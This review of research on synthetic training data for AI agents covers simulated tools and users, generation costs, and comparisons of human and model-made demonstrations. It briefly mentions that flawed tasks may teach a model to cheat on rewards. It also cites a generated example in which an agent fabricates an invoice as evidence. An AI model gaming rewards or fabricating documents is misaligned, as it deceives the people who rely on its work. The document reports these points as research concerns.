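| Training data | Airline | Phone support | Shop | BFCL, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8% | 32.5% | 28.1% |
| Maths and search problems only | 22.0% | 26.1% | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| Tool tasks added, with full instructions | 22.0% | 28.9% | 35.3% | 39.1% |
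| Tool tasks added, with details withheld | 34.5% | 38.2% | 57.2% | 42.6% |

Training on thousands of invented tools barely improved the model when the request contained all the details. Nearly all the benefit came from tasks in which the agent had to ask questions. The result is encouraging for training agents cheaply, but it only weakly supports the idea that models need to practise with a huge range of tools.

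In a smaller trial with 5,000 tasks, it made no difference whether Qwen3-30B or the much larger Qwen3-235B simulated the tools. Lyu and colleagues conclude that imitating a tool is easy. The quality of the replies may instead hardly matter for these benchmarks, which would explain why a transcription of a non-existent recording is good enough.

Crouse and colleagues designed their method for companies that can share descriptions of their tools but not the tools themselves. As in GOAT, a model writes the calls first, then a request that mentions only some of them. For example, a user who asks for film tickets needn't mention looking up the showtimes. A second prediction of the calls, made from the request alone, serves as a check. After this check, a model makes up the results of the calls.

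Training on 5,000 of these conversations raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on BFCL's longer conversations from 9.3% to 27.0%. In the same comparison, Llama-3.1-8B trained on APIGen-MT's data scored 69.1%. Running calls on a real database may have helped APIGen-MT a lot, but it also used stronger models to generate its data.

### Tool use extracted from ordinary text

The methods described so far start from a list of tools, websites or imaginary people. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces GEM, which instead starts from web pages that explain how to do something. GEM can therefore cover tasks that have no published API, such as claiming back a hospital bill.

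In a sample of about 250,000 passages from a large collection of web text, around 14% described a procedure with several steps. In one passage, a person who writes on photos before printing them copies the picture, clicks "edit", and adds text in any colour and in a font size from 8 to 96.

A model uses this passage to design tools for copying an image, opening an editor, adding text and printing, and turns the range of font sizes into a rule. Another model, GLM-4.6, writes the whole conversation in one go, including the user's messages and the tools' replies. The user wants "Summer 2024" on a holiday photo, and the agent asks where the file is and where the text should go. When the user asks for size 150, the agent explains the limit. The printer then fails, and the agent tries another.

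A second pass makes each conversation longer and more difficult. Fixed rules then remove about 30% of the conversations, and a model removes another 10% for containing invented details. The remaining ones have an average of 46 messages and 16 tool calls. (Toucan's have about six turns.)

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 10,000 of these conversations and compared the result with models trained on other data sets:

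| Training data for Qwen3-32B | BFCL, several turns | τ²-bench, airline | τ²-bench, shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 21.0% | 43.2% |
| APIGen-MT | 29.5% | 36.0% | 44.5% |
| Toucan | 35.0% | 30.0% | 43.9% |
| GEM | 44.9% | 35.5% | 55.5% |

GEM did about as well as APIGen-MT on the airline tasks and better on the shop tasks, although APIGen-MT's conversations come from the same shop and airline as the test. The web text may not explain all of GEM's advantage. Without the second pass, which made the conversations harder, GEM's BFCL score was only 32.5%, lower than Toucan's, so much of the advantage came from that pass.

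Xu and colleagues' scores aren't comparable with Crouse and colleagues', though. Qwen3-8B without extra training scored 18.0% on BFCL's longer conversations in Xu and colleagues' tests, but 37.0% in Crouse and colleagues'.

For rarely used tools, GEM's advantage is that a web page can contain knowledge that a tool description lacks, such as the order of the steps or an important limit. A page about filing court documents might teach an agent some of what a clerk knows. But the tools are guesses, and a real photo editor's API would have different names and parameters, so the agent would still need the API's description. The web also covers some kinds of work much better than others, and instructions for a company's internal software are rarely public. A model that sorted the procedures put 22% of them under customer support and 16% under research and data.

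### Generated tools in leading models

Several developers of large open models now train on invented tools. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a tool simulator to generate conversations for Kimi K2, according to Fang and colleagues. *Agent World Model* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2's developers created thousands of environments that run as code, but released neither the environments nor the program that makes them.

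Lyu and colleagues conclude from the technical reports on Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax M2 that synthetic data is now at the core of reinforcement learning for agents. They also complain that the reports give few details of how the developers made it. All five models come from Chinese companies, so the reports are only weak evidence of how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train agents. Without the data, outsiders can't check how much of it is good or how much it improved each model.

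*Qwen-AgentWorld* extends this approach by using language models to simulate many kinds of environments, including search engines and real MCP servers. Its review of related work mentions a separate project, Agent-World, with nearly 2,000 environments.

### Whether success survives a more accurate simulation

An agent that succeeds with invented tools might fail with real ones. Running the same tasks on both would test this, but a tool that never existed has no real version to compare it with. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) could make a comparison in *6GAgentGym* because they had NS-3, a detailed simulator of mobile networks.

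NS-3 was too slow for training, so they fine-tuned a small language model to imitate it. The small model reads each tool call and predicts six properties of the network, such as delay, data loss and throughput. Agents trained and took their tests with this model. The researchers then replayed the agents' calls for 120 tasks in NS-3:

| Agent | Success with the small model | Success in NS-3 |
|---|---|---|
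| GPT-5 | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.8% | 43.3% |
| Their 8-billion-parameter agent, fine-tuned | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| The same agent after reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 47.5% |
| A simple set of fixed rules | 21.7% | 21.7% |

The language-model agents lost 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points, or three or four tasks out of 120. Reinforcement learning with the small model had raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's score by 5.8 points. The agent kept 5.0 of those points in NS-3, so it had learned mostly real skills and not just the small model's quirks. The loss was under one point on the shortest tasks and about four points on the longest, where small errors have more time to add up.

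This result is encouraging but close to a best case. The small model had learned from NS-3's own records, whereas the model that simulated the newsletter tools had no records to learn from. NS-3 is itself a simulator, and a live network could be less predictable. Because Chen and colleagues replayed recorded calls, the agents could not respond to what NS-3 did differently, so the true loss could be larger or smaller.

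The same project also provides some evidence that tools should keep track of what the agent has done. Training on conversations with fixed, prerecorded tool results gave a success rate of 37.0%, compared with 41.8% when the results reflected the agent's earlier changes.

### Simulated users compared with real people

Almost all of these projects also use a model as the customer, both in training and in the benchmarks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked how realistic these simulated customers are. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, gave them the same agent and instructions a simulated user would get, and compared them with 31 models.

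Part of the comparison counts how often people and models do certain things, such as being polite or expressing uncertainty. If the rate is *H* for people and *M* for the model, the score is

2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*) × 100

If people were polite in 20% of their messages and a model in 60%, the model would score 50 for politeness. Zhou and colleagues average several such scores with measures of how often the agent succeeds and how the customer rates it afterwards. Comparing one group of people with another gives an overall score of 92.7, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

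The models playing customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they adjusted their approach instead of complaining as a person would have. They also rated the agent higher than people did. More capable models were not reliably better at this role, and models designed to imitate people mostly did worse than ordinary ones.

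Replacing people with simulated users changed the agent's success rate less than these differences in manner might suggest. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates at each level. The agent's success rates with different groups of people differed by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Its rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by 9.6 points, only slightly more, even though GPT-4o's style was among the least human. But with GPT-5.1 the difference was 17.2 points. A developer can therefore get a rough success rate from some simulated users, but probably can't tell which ones without comparing them with people.

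In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study of τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on hard ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

Both studies are about testing agents, so the effect on training is less certain. An agent whose customers always explain everything at once will get little practice in asking for missing details. The private notes in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* address this problem, and the large improvement they brought suggests that it matters. Even there, the simulated customer knows that the recording lasts exactly 85 seconds, while a real customer might say "not long" or send the wrong file.

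### Natural wording and unnatural requests

Generated conversations can sound human. In *TRACER*, Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) generated extra conversations to test their system for helping agents find tools. They showed three reviewers pairs of conversations, one from τ²-bench and one they had generated, and asked which one a human had written. In the 59 pairs where the reviewers made a choice, they picked the generated conversation 40 times (67.8%).

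The study shows only that one set of model-written conversations sounded more natural than another, because the τ²-bench conversations weren't really written by humans either. They came from tests in which a model played the agent and the user was simulated. In one of them, the customer opens by asking the shop's agent to guess a famous poem. In the synthetic conversation paired with it, the customer gives a name and zip code and asks for a return label. The reviewers were also colleagues of the researchers, although they had no part in the project.

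More importantly, the reviewers had instructions to judge only the wording, not the topic. They also saw only one pair at a time, so they could not have judged the mix of topics. Suppose that 60% of a shop's real customers want to track a parcel, 30% want to return something and 10% want something else. A generated set might have 20%, 50% and 30%. Every message in it could be natural, but an agent trained on it would get too much practice with returns and too little with tracking parcels.

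One way to measure this is to add up the differences and halve the total:

(|60 − 20| + |30 − 50| + |10 − 30|) / 2 = 40%

This means 40% of the generated requests would have to change topic to match the real ones. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measure to the tools each data set uses. It also compares the number of calls, the order of the tools, the length of the requests and many other features, and combines the results into a score for fidelity, meaning similarity to the real data. It gives a separate score for validity, meaning whether the calls and answers do what the user asked.

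In one trial, they extended a set of requests about tourist attractions with three methods:

| Method | Validity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Replace keywords in existing requests | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Generate new data with Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Generate new data with GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Replacing keywords kept the data similar to the original requests but broke some of it. After "art" became "sporting", for example, a user who wanted sporting attractions could still get a question about museums or concerts. Almost all of Llama's data was correct, so a filter like APIGen-MT's or Toucan's would let it through, but it matched the original requests poorly. A better generator largely solved the problem in this case. However, Wang and colleagues designed the scores for test data and did not establish how much low-fidelity data harms a model trained on it.

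They also had to use existing benchmarks as the "real" data, because measuring fidelity requires a record of what people actually ask for, and companies usually keep such records private. A rarely used tool may also have received too few requests for anyone to know what a typical one looks like.

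## The cost of a trajectory, from AgentSynth's figures

Generated examples cost from about $0.05 for a SyntheticAgentTraceQA trajectory to $9 for a Firefly task. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a desktop trajectory of about 50 steps at $0.60 and compares it with $4 to $425 for a human-made task. At the top of that range, generation would be about 700 times cheaper, but most of this gap comes from comparing two different products.

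### Six easy tasks in a row

AgentSynth runs in OSWorld, an existing environment for testing agents on a virtual Ubuntu computer with ordinary applications. It starts with a short description of an imaginary person, such as a senior at Kentucky Wesleyan College. GPT-4.1 looks at the desktop and proposes a simple task this person might do, in this case searching for the college's 2024 academic calendar.

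Two models then carry out the task in at most ten steps. GPT-4.1 chooses each action from a screenshot, and OpenAI's computer-use-preview model works out where to click. A smaller model judges from the screenshots whether the task succeeded. If the agent completed only part of the task, GPT-4.1 rewrites the task to describe what the agent did.

GPT-4.1 then proposes a follow-up that builds on the result. The student's five follow-ups were:

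1. Find the graduation date.
2. Open the calendar application.
3. Scroll back from March 2025 to June 2024.
4. Create a "Graduation Day" event, with a note about bringing a gown.
5. Add a reminder for the day before.

Finally, the model merges the six tasks into a single request to find the date, create the event and set the reminder. It also merges the first two, the first three and so on, so one trajectory yields six tasks of increasing difficulty.

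An agent that sees only the merged request has to plan the whole job, while the generator never had to plan more than a few clicks ahead. An agent based on GPT-5.1 succeeded on 62% of the one-part tasks and 14% of the six-part ones. The generator's success rate fell only from 65% to 52%. When Xie and colleagues asked for a long task in one go, they got a complete trajectory only 11% of the time.

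People who reviewed 100 examples judged 91% feasible and realistic. Some of the published examples are still odd. In one, a whistleblower wants to report an art dealer for selling forgeries, and the agent creates the dealer's invoice itself to submit as evidence. People also completed only 70% of a sample of 20 six-part tasks, so some of the tasks may be unclear or impossible.

The prompts rule out tasks that require a login or send an email, which excludes much office work. Xie and colleagues used the tasks to test agents and did not train a model on the trajectories, so their figures show the cost of an example but not how much a student model would learn from it.

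### Where the two prices come from

The $0.60 is model usage fees. Each step costs about $0.011, mostly for reading screenshots, so 50 steps cost about $0.55. Xie and colleagues also report a cost of $0.10 per task because each trajectory yields six tasks, but those tasks share most of their steps.

To estimate the cost of human work, AgentSynth estimated the hours people spent building three benchmarks and assumed a wage of $2 to $25 an hour. The upper figure is for graduate students, who build many benchmarks, and the lower is for workers in some low-income countries.

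| Benchmark | Hours per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 2 | $4 to $50 |
| OSWorld | 4.4 | $8.80 to $110 |
| TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company | 17 | $34 to $425 |

OSWorld and TheAgentCompany report their total hours. The τ-bench figure is a guess based on three minutes to inspect each of 40 trial runs. It leaves out the work of designing the database and tools.

All these hours went into benchmark tasks. The maker of such a task has to think of it, prepare the files and write a reliable check, which usually takes much longer than doing the task once. The OSWorld students spent 1,800 hours on 412 tasks without recording a full set of demonstrations. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) describes how two other graduate students later worked out step-by-step solutions for 369 of the tasks. By contrast, each AgentSynth task comes with a trajectory but has no checking program of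 its own.

At $0.10 each, AgentSynth's 6,000 or so tasks cost about $600 in fees. The price is this low only because other people had already built OSWorld, the computer environment that the generator used for free.

Human demonstrations are a fairer comparison, and they can be cheap. *OpenCUA* (2025) reports that people recorded about 22,000 desktop tasks in six months for about $20,000, or $0.91 each. They completed roughly ten an hour, which implies an hourly wage of about $9. A model then wrote the reasoning behind the actions for another $0.60 per task, which is as much as a whole AgentSynth trajectory costs.

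Those demonstrations took about six minutes each, and many were probably shorter than AgentSynth's. The annotators chose from more than 200 of the most popular websites and applications, because their familiarity with software varied, especially with professional tools. Longer tasks and less familiar software would cost more. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), professional annotators recorded 850 long desktop trajectories in 166 hours of video, or about 12 minutes each. At $25 an hour, the recording time alone would cost $4.90 per trajectory. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates that a person needs three hours to research and produce a document, which costs $45 at $15 an hour.

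For short tasks in familiar software, people and models cost about the same. Models become cheaper relative to people as tasks get longer, but these figures don't support a 700-fold difference in cost for demonstrations of the same work.

### Adding the environment and the mistakes

A fuller estimate of the cost of one correct example is

(c/p + F/N) / q

where *c* is the cost of an attempt, *p* is the share of attempts that the developer keeps, *F* is the fixed cost of the environment, *N* is the number of examples kept, and *q* is the share of those that are correct.

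Chaining easy tasks saves money because of the first term. A developer who keeps 52% of attempts needs about 1.9 attempts for each kept example, while one who keeps 11% needs about nine.

AgentSynth's figures can fill in part of the formula, with $0.60 for *c/p* and 0.88 for *q*. The environment's cost of $100,000 is only an illustration:

| Environment | Examples kept | Generation, each | Environment, each | Cost per correct example |
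|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Any number | $0.60 | $0 | $0.68 |
| $100,000 | 6,000 | $0.60 | $16.67 | $19.62 |
| $100,000 | 600,000 | $0.60 | $0.17 | $0.87 |

With 6,000 examples, the environment makes up 97% of the cost. It costs more than generation until the developer has kept about 167,000 examples ($100,000 / $0.60).

The $0.60 may be too low for *c/p*, because AgentSynth does not specify whether it includes failed runs. If it excludes them, a 52% success rate raises *c/p* to $1.15 and the cost per correct example in a free environment to $1.31.

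The 0.88 is also a rough stand-in. It is how often the verifier agreed with people about whether an attempt had succeeded, which isn't the same as the share of accepted attempts that are correct. That share depends on how often the agent succeeds in the first place. In a separate test, the verifier accepted 94% of successful attempts with harmless changes to the screen, and 12% of near misses, such as a file saved under almost the right name. If half of all attempts truly succeed, these rates give

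q = (0.5 × 0.94) / (0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.89

If only one attempt in five succeeds, *q* drops to 0.66. Bad examples would therefore make up a larger share of what the same verifier accepts for software on which the agent often fails, which probably includes much of the long tail.

### What experts and environments cost in 2026

The assumed wage of $25 an hour is far below what experts now earn for this work. Mercor reports an average contracted rate of $90 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. The job board AITraining.jobs gives a lower figure, a median advertised rate of $50.

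A 17-hour task would cost $1,530 at Mercor's average hourly rate and $6,800 at the attorney's, compared with the $34 to $425 that Xie and colleagues calculated. The two higher figures exclude the margin of the company that finds and manages the experts.

The $1,530 is consistent with what AI developers pay. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build environments, for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. Several said a training task usually costs $200 to $2,000, including the means of grading it. A price of $20,000 was possible but rare. Exclusive rights to a task or environment made the price four or five times higher.

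Environments vary even more in price. Barber and Denain give prices of about $20,000 for a copy of a website and around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complicated product like Slack. One environment might support hundreds of different tasks. With 500 tasks, the website copy would add $40 to the cost of each, and the Slack copy $600. Spreading the cost over 600,000 examples, as in the table, would require many more different tasks than most applications offer.

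A model can write an environment for much less, as in *Agent World Model*. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, cites an average of about $4 per environment for another system, AutoEnv. At that price the fixed cost hardly matters. But one laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many website copies were buggy and useless because their makers had let a model write the code without much care.

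The market for expert data has grown quickly even though generated data is cheap. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced a $750 million investment that valued the company at $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

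This is good evidence that leading developers still find expert work worth buying, but much of that work is different from what AgentSynth automates. According to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026), Mercor's experts write tasks and the verifiers that score them, as the experts behind CoreCraft's training tasks did. The agent then produces its own trajectories. Mercor bought Deeptune, which had recreated hundreds of business applications, because Foody thinks environments are now the main constraint on training. He has an interest in selling them, but Barber and Denain's interviewees also described a shortage of good ones.

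### When generation is a small part of the bill

At $90 an hour, the $0.60 spent generating a trajectory would buy 24 seconds of an expert's time. Most human checks take much longer, so they cost more than the trajectory itself. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates the cost of two earlier projects in which people labelled agents' records. One took about 27.5 minutes per record, or $9.20 at $20 an hour. The other took 115 minutes, or $38 at the same rate, because four more people reviewed the first annotator's work. Those annotators had to do more than mark each record as a success or failure, so a simple check would cost less.

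Adding a $9.20 check to every example in the table's last row would raise the cost per correct example from $0.87 to $11.33. Checking one example in 20 would raise it only to $1.39. The developer could estimate from that sample how many examples are wrong, but most of the wrong ones would stay in the data.

The price of an example also matters less when training on it is expensive. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computing power per task. If an expert's task costs $1,000 and is always sound, the total is $3,400. A generated task may cost almost nothing to make, but training on it uses the same computing power, so if a fraction *q* of generated tasks are sound, the total per sound task is about $2,400/*q*. When *q* is below about 0.71, this is more than the expert's $3,400, even if sound tasks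 from both sources are equally useful for training.

Firefly's accepted tasks, of which people judged 78% to be good, would do slightly better than the expert's. The difference depends on the type of fault. A developer can drop a task that no attempt solves before it wastes much computing power. A task that rewards a wrong answer is harder to notice and may teach the model to cheat. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named this as a top concern, and one said preventing it takes many rounds of revision.

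Fixed costs add the most to each example when a tool is rarely used, because they are spread over fewer useful examples. Suppose a developer pays $20,000 for a copy of an obscure laboratory program and wants 100 examples of its use. The copy adds $200 to each example, and half an hour of checking by an expert adds $45. Generation, at $0.60, is about 0.2% of the total, so a cheaper model would save almost nothing. Having a model write the copy would save far more, but someone who knows the original program would still have to check that the copy behaves like it.

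## MolmoWeb's comparison of human and generated demonstrations

Human demonstrations of short tasks can cost about as much as generated ones, so the choice between them depends on how much a model learns from each. The API-Bank project left this question open. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026), most of them at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), came much closer to an answer. They trained web-browsing agents on human and model-generated demonstrations, including one set of each that followed the same instructions. The generated demonstrations produced a much better agent.

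MolmoWeb agents are small, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and work from screenshots. At each step, the agent writes a short thought about what to do, then clicks, types or scrolls.

### Recording people and recording a model

One of the tasks is to find Lavazza coffee for pickup at Walgreens, an American pharmacy chain. The instructions for a human demonstrator break it into steps:

1. Go to walgreens.com.
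2. Search for coffee.
3. Filter the results by brand (Lavazza) and availability (pickup).
4. Open the most relevant product.

Crowdworkers managed by the data company Snorkel AI carried out tasks like this in a browser with an extension that recorded their clicks, scrolls and keystrokes and took screenshots. They ticked off each step as they went. If a step was impossible, perhaps because the site had no such filter, they did what they could and left a note. A person reviewed every recording, and those that failed went back to be corrected or redone.

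The extension could miss a screenshot if a worker clicked before the page had loaded, so the guidelines required workers to wait after each action, and a warning appeared if they went too fast.

The finished data set has 36,000 human demonstrations on about 1,100 websites. According to Ai2's project announcement, *MolmoWeb* (2026), this was the largest public collection of its kind. It leaves out tasks that need a login or payment.

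The main teacher for the generated demonstrations was Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. It worked from each page's accessibility tree rather than from screenshots. The tree is a text outline that browsers produce for screen readers, and every button, link and text box in it had a number. The teacher chose a number, and a program converted it into a position on the screen and saved a screenshot for the student. The researchers kept only the trajectories that a judge model rated successful.

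Gupta and colleagues also generated some trajectories with three models, where one sets the next small goal, a second acts and a third checks the result. This method raised the success rate on WebVoyager from 74.4% to 78.5%. They generated others with a program that follows links through 500 popular websites without using a model. A model then writes a request to suit each trajectory.

### The matched test and the larger one

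For the matched test, people and the teacher each produced 2,700 trajectories from the same instructions. The researchers trained one model on each set:

| Source of the 2,700 trajectories | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop (shopping on Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.4% | 9.0% | 19.8% |
| Teacher model | 53.0% | 16.8% | 24.4% |

They also compared nearly everything they had collected from each source at the time:

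| Training trajectories | Number | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 28,000 | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| Generated only | 106,000 | 67.8% | 22.0% |
| Both | 134,000 | 68.5% | 21.4% |

Adding 28,000 human demonstrations to the generated ones raised the score by 0.7 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 0.6 on the other. Changes that small could easily be due to chance.

On WebVoyager, an agent trained only on 2,700 human demonstrations scored 35.4%, while one trained only on 28,000 scored 27.8%. Ten times as much of the same data should not lower the score by 7.6 points, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

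One possible explanation is the rest of the training mixture. In the matched test, Gupta and colleagues mixed both sets with their perception data, millions of examples of finding and reading things in a screenshot. They do not specify whether they also added this data to the 28,000 demonstrations. Without it, the model would have had to learn where to click from the demonstrations alone.

Two details count against this explanation. The larger human set did better than the small one on Online-Mind2Web, where missing perception data should have hurt it too. The run with both sources also has exactly the same WebVoyager score, 68.5%, as a run on the full mixture, which does include perception data. If they are the same run, the larger test probably had perception data throughout. (Their Online-Mind2Web scores are 21.4% and 21.9%, so they may not be.)

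A difference in tasks fits the scores better. The handwritten tasks for the teacher model focused mainly on WebVoyager's 15 websites, while the tasks for people were more varied. If the 2,700 shared instructions came from the teacher's tasks, the crowdworkers' demonstrations in the matched test were mostly on WebVoyager's sites. Training on them would raise the WebVoyager score but do little for the score on Online-Mind2Web, which covers 136 sites. But the paper does not establish where the shared instructions came from, so the reversal remains unexplained.

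The larger test is therefore a poor measure of the value of human demonstrations. The matched test is much better evidence because both sides had the same instructions, number of trajectories and perception data.

### Why people's demonstrations taught less

Gupta and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. They did not test any of them separately, but some fit the evidence better than others.

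People explored more than the teacher model did, especially on unfamiliar websites. The paper reports an average of 20.8 steps for human demonstrations in the final data set (its totals imply about 17), compared with 11.4 for the teacher working alone. Longer tasks may explain some of the difference, but a student model fine-tuned on the demonstrations also copies any detours in them.

The larger test, and apparently the matched one as well, stopped each agent after 30 steps, which penalized detours. Even the teacher scored lower under this limit, reaching 74.4% on WebVoyager with 30 steps and 85.6% with 100. A student that had learned to take detours would probably lose more. There is no human-only result with the higher limit, so some of the human data's disadvantage may come from the 30-step limit.

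Another weakness is that the researchers generated the thoughts in the human demonstrations afterwards, because the recordings contained people's clicks but not their reasons. A thought written to fit a known click may not be the real reason for it. This could matter a lot, since Ouajdi and colleagues' student model answered far fewer questions when it trained on reasoning added afterwards. However, the problem comes from how the project used the recordings, and people could explain their steps aloud as they work.

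The accessibility tree probably helped the teacher take direct routes, because it describes parts of the page that are hard to spot in a screenshot. Using the tree could also have harmed the student, which receives only the screenshot, because the screenshot doesn't always show the reason for the teacher's click. In *Trajectory2Gym*, Hu and colleagues exclude steps based on hidden information for this reason. In MolmoWeb, the benefit of direct routes apparently outweighed the harm.

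Success filtering is harder to assess. WebVoyager's own judge selected the generated trajectories used to train the student, and WebVoyager then graded the student by the same method. Human demonstrations could include a best attempt at an impossible step. This gave the generated data an advantage on WebVoyager, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the generated data also scored nearly twice as high on Online-Mind2Web, which has a different judge. Running the human recordings through the same judge would have been a cheap way to find out how much the filter mattered.

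Some actions appear only in the human data, such as dragging an object or scrolling inside one panel of a page. The model trained only on human data sometimes scrolled inside a panel, but the model trained on both sources almost always scrolled the whole page. Adding the generated examples had effectively suppressed a skill that only people had demonstrated. This may hardly affect a benchmark average, but it would matter for tasks that involve a long list in a side panel.

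The smaller amount of human data, which Gupta and colleagues also mention, is the least convincing reason. The two sets in the matched test were the same size, and a model trained on just 1% of the full mixture scored 44.5% on WebVoyager, compared with 27.8% for one trained on 28,000 human demonstrations.

Generated demonstrations can be as messy as human ones. In *SynthAgent*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier method called Explorer, which adjusts the task while the agent is working on it. Explorer changed the task an average of 8.6 times per attempt, and 68.3% of its attempts ran out of steps. Their own method has a model delete redundant steps once the trajectory is complete. The same editing might improve human recordings at little cost.

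### The gap between student and teacher

The final 8-billion-parameter agent trained on all of the data, but it still does worse than Gemini 3 Flash reading the accessibility tree. With up to 100 steps per task, they scored:

| | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 85.6% | 44.8% | 55.3% | 63.5% |
| MolmoWeb, 8 billion parameters | 78.2% | 35.3% | 42.3% | 49.5% |
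| Gap in points | 7.4 | 9.5 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

The student's task is harder because it must read text from a picture and find the exact place to click, while the teacher only outputs a number. The student is also presumably a much smaller model.

Human demonstrations could help a student outperform its teacher, because people can do things that the teacher can't. About 23% of the final training mixture consists of human demonstrations and short clips cut from them, but the student still scored below the teacher on all four benchmarks.

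### Desktop and phone agents

Desktop comparisons also favour generated data, but none is as well matched as MolmoWeb's. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) started from UI-TARS, a 7-billion-parameter agent that completed 26.3% of OSWorld's tasks. Fine-tuning it on OpenCUA's 22,500 human recordings lowered that to 8–10%, while fine-tuning it instead on 93,000 generated trajectories raised it to 45.0%.

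The generated set was four times as large as the human set, and the model trained on it for about 4,800 steps instead of 750. But the extra training explains only part of the gap. In runs of about 700 steps, the model trained on generated data scored 27.3%, or 30.9% when the researchers balanced the combinations of applications.

The choice of tasks probably explains more. Most human recordings involve a single application, while many generated tasks combine several. Some generated tasks also begin from OSWorld's own example set-ups, so they resemble the test. Jung and colleagues also blame annotator errors.

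The human recordings are clearly of some use, since OpenCUA's own 7-billion-parameter model was trained on them and scores 25.0%. UI-TARS may have done badly because its earlier training had already taught it different behavior. The run on generated data also started badly, at 11.7%, before recovering.

That generated data also relied on people's work. The model Kimi-K2.5 invented the tasks and carried them out, but its prompts included instructions from the human data set as examples of style. Many of the tasks used real spreadsheets and presentations that people had made.

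Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoGUIWorld*, also generated the software. A model plans a series of actions, and an image generator edits a picture of the screen to show the effect of each one, so no application runs. Another model marks where to click, and a quality check removes steps where the picture doesn't match the action.

A model trained on about 80,000 single-step examples made this way scored higher on all four benchmarks than one trained on 350,000 from OpenCUA's human recordings. The largest gap was on ScienceBoard, a test of scientific software, where the first model scored 32.2% and the second 16.8%. The starting model scored 14.0%. The two trained models ran with different settings, so the true gap could be smaller.

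Of these tests, ScienceBoard is the most relevant to rarely used tools. Training on the generated pictures raised success from 6.5% to 48.4% in KAlgebra, a mathematics program, and from 37.9% to 55.2% in ChimeraX, which displays molecules. OpenCUA's annotators had worked with popular applications, so the comparison may reflect which software each data set covered more than who made the demonstrations. The same training also lowered success on OSWorld's Chrome tasks from 39.0% to 26.0%.

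The phone results are less favourable to generated data. *GSAR* (2026) reports scores on AndroidControl, a test in which the agent chooses the next action in a phone app. Given only the overall goal, a model trained on data generated by the OS-Genesis method got the action exactly right 44.4% of the time, compared with 54.2% and 56.5% for two models trained on a mixture of human and generated data.

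These models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence. AndroidControl also counts an action as correct when it matches a human demonstrator's, which favours models trained on human demonstrations. *OS-Genesis* (2024) reports that the generator had encountered only 20 of the 833 apps in the test.

### A robotics test that favoured people

Human demonstrations worked much better than generated ones in a matched test with a simulated robot arm. In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) trained the same control model on 50 demonstrations of each of 29 simple tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. One version learned from demonstrations by people steering the arm by remote control, and the other from demonstrations by an automatic teacher. Both versions received the same amount of training.

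The automatic teacher is a program that gets the exact position of every object from the simulator and moves the arm through a list of points. When it fails, GPT-5.5 reads the log, looks at pictures of the attempt and revises the list. Only successful attempts become training data.

| | Average success |
|---|---|
| Automatic teacher, one attempt | 73.6% |
| Student trained on human demonstrations | 97.7% |
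| Student trained on generated demonstrations | 56.7% |
| The same student after reinforcement learning | 96.0% |

MolmoWeb also gave its teacher information that the student lacked and filtered out the teacher's failures. So neither feature guarantees that generated demonstrations will be better than human ones.

The automatic teacher's movements were obviously jerkier than people's. It pushed the arm's controls to their limits in 15.8% of frames, compared with 2.7% for people. Kingetsu and colleagues therefore slowed the teacher to human speeds and generated the data again. On the tasks in this trial, the student's success rose only from 55.3% to 60.2%, while human demonstrations gave 97.8%. Smoother movement closed less than an eighth of the gap, and the rest is still unexplained. The researchers suggest that the arm's path and how it grips objects may matter.

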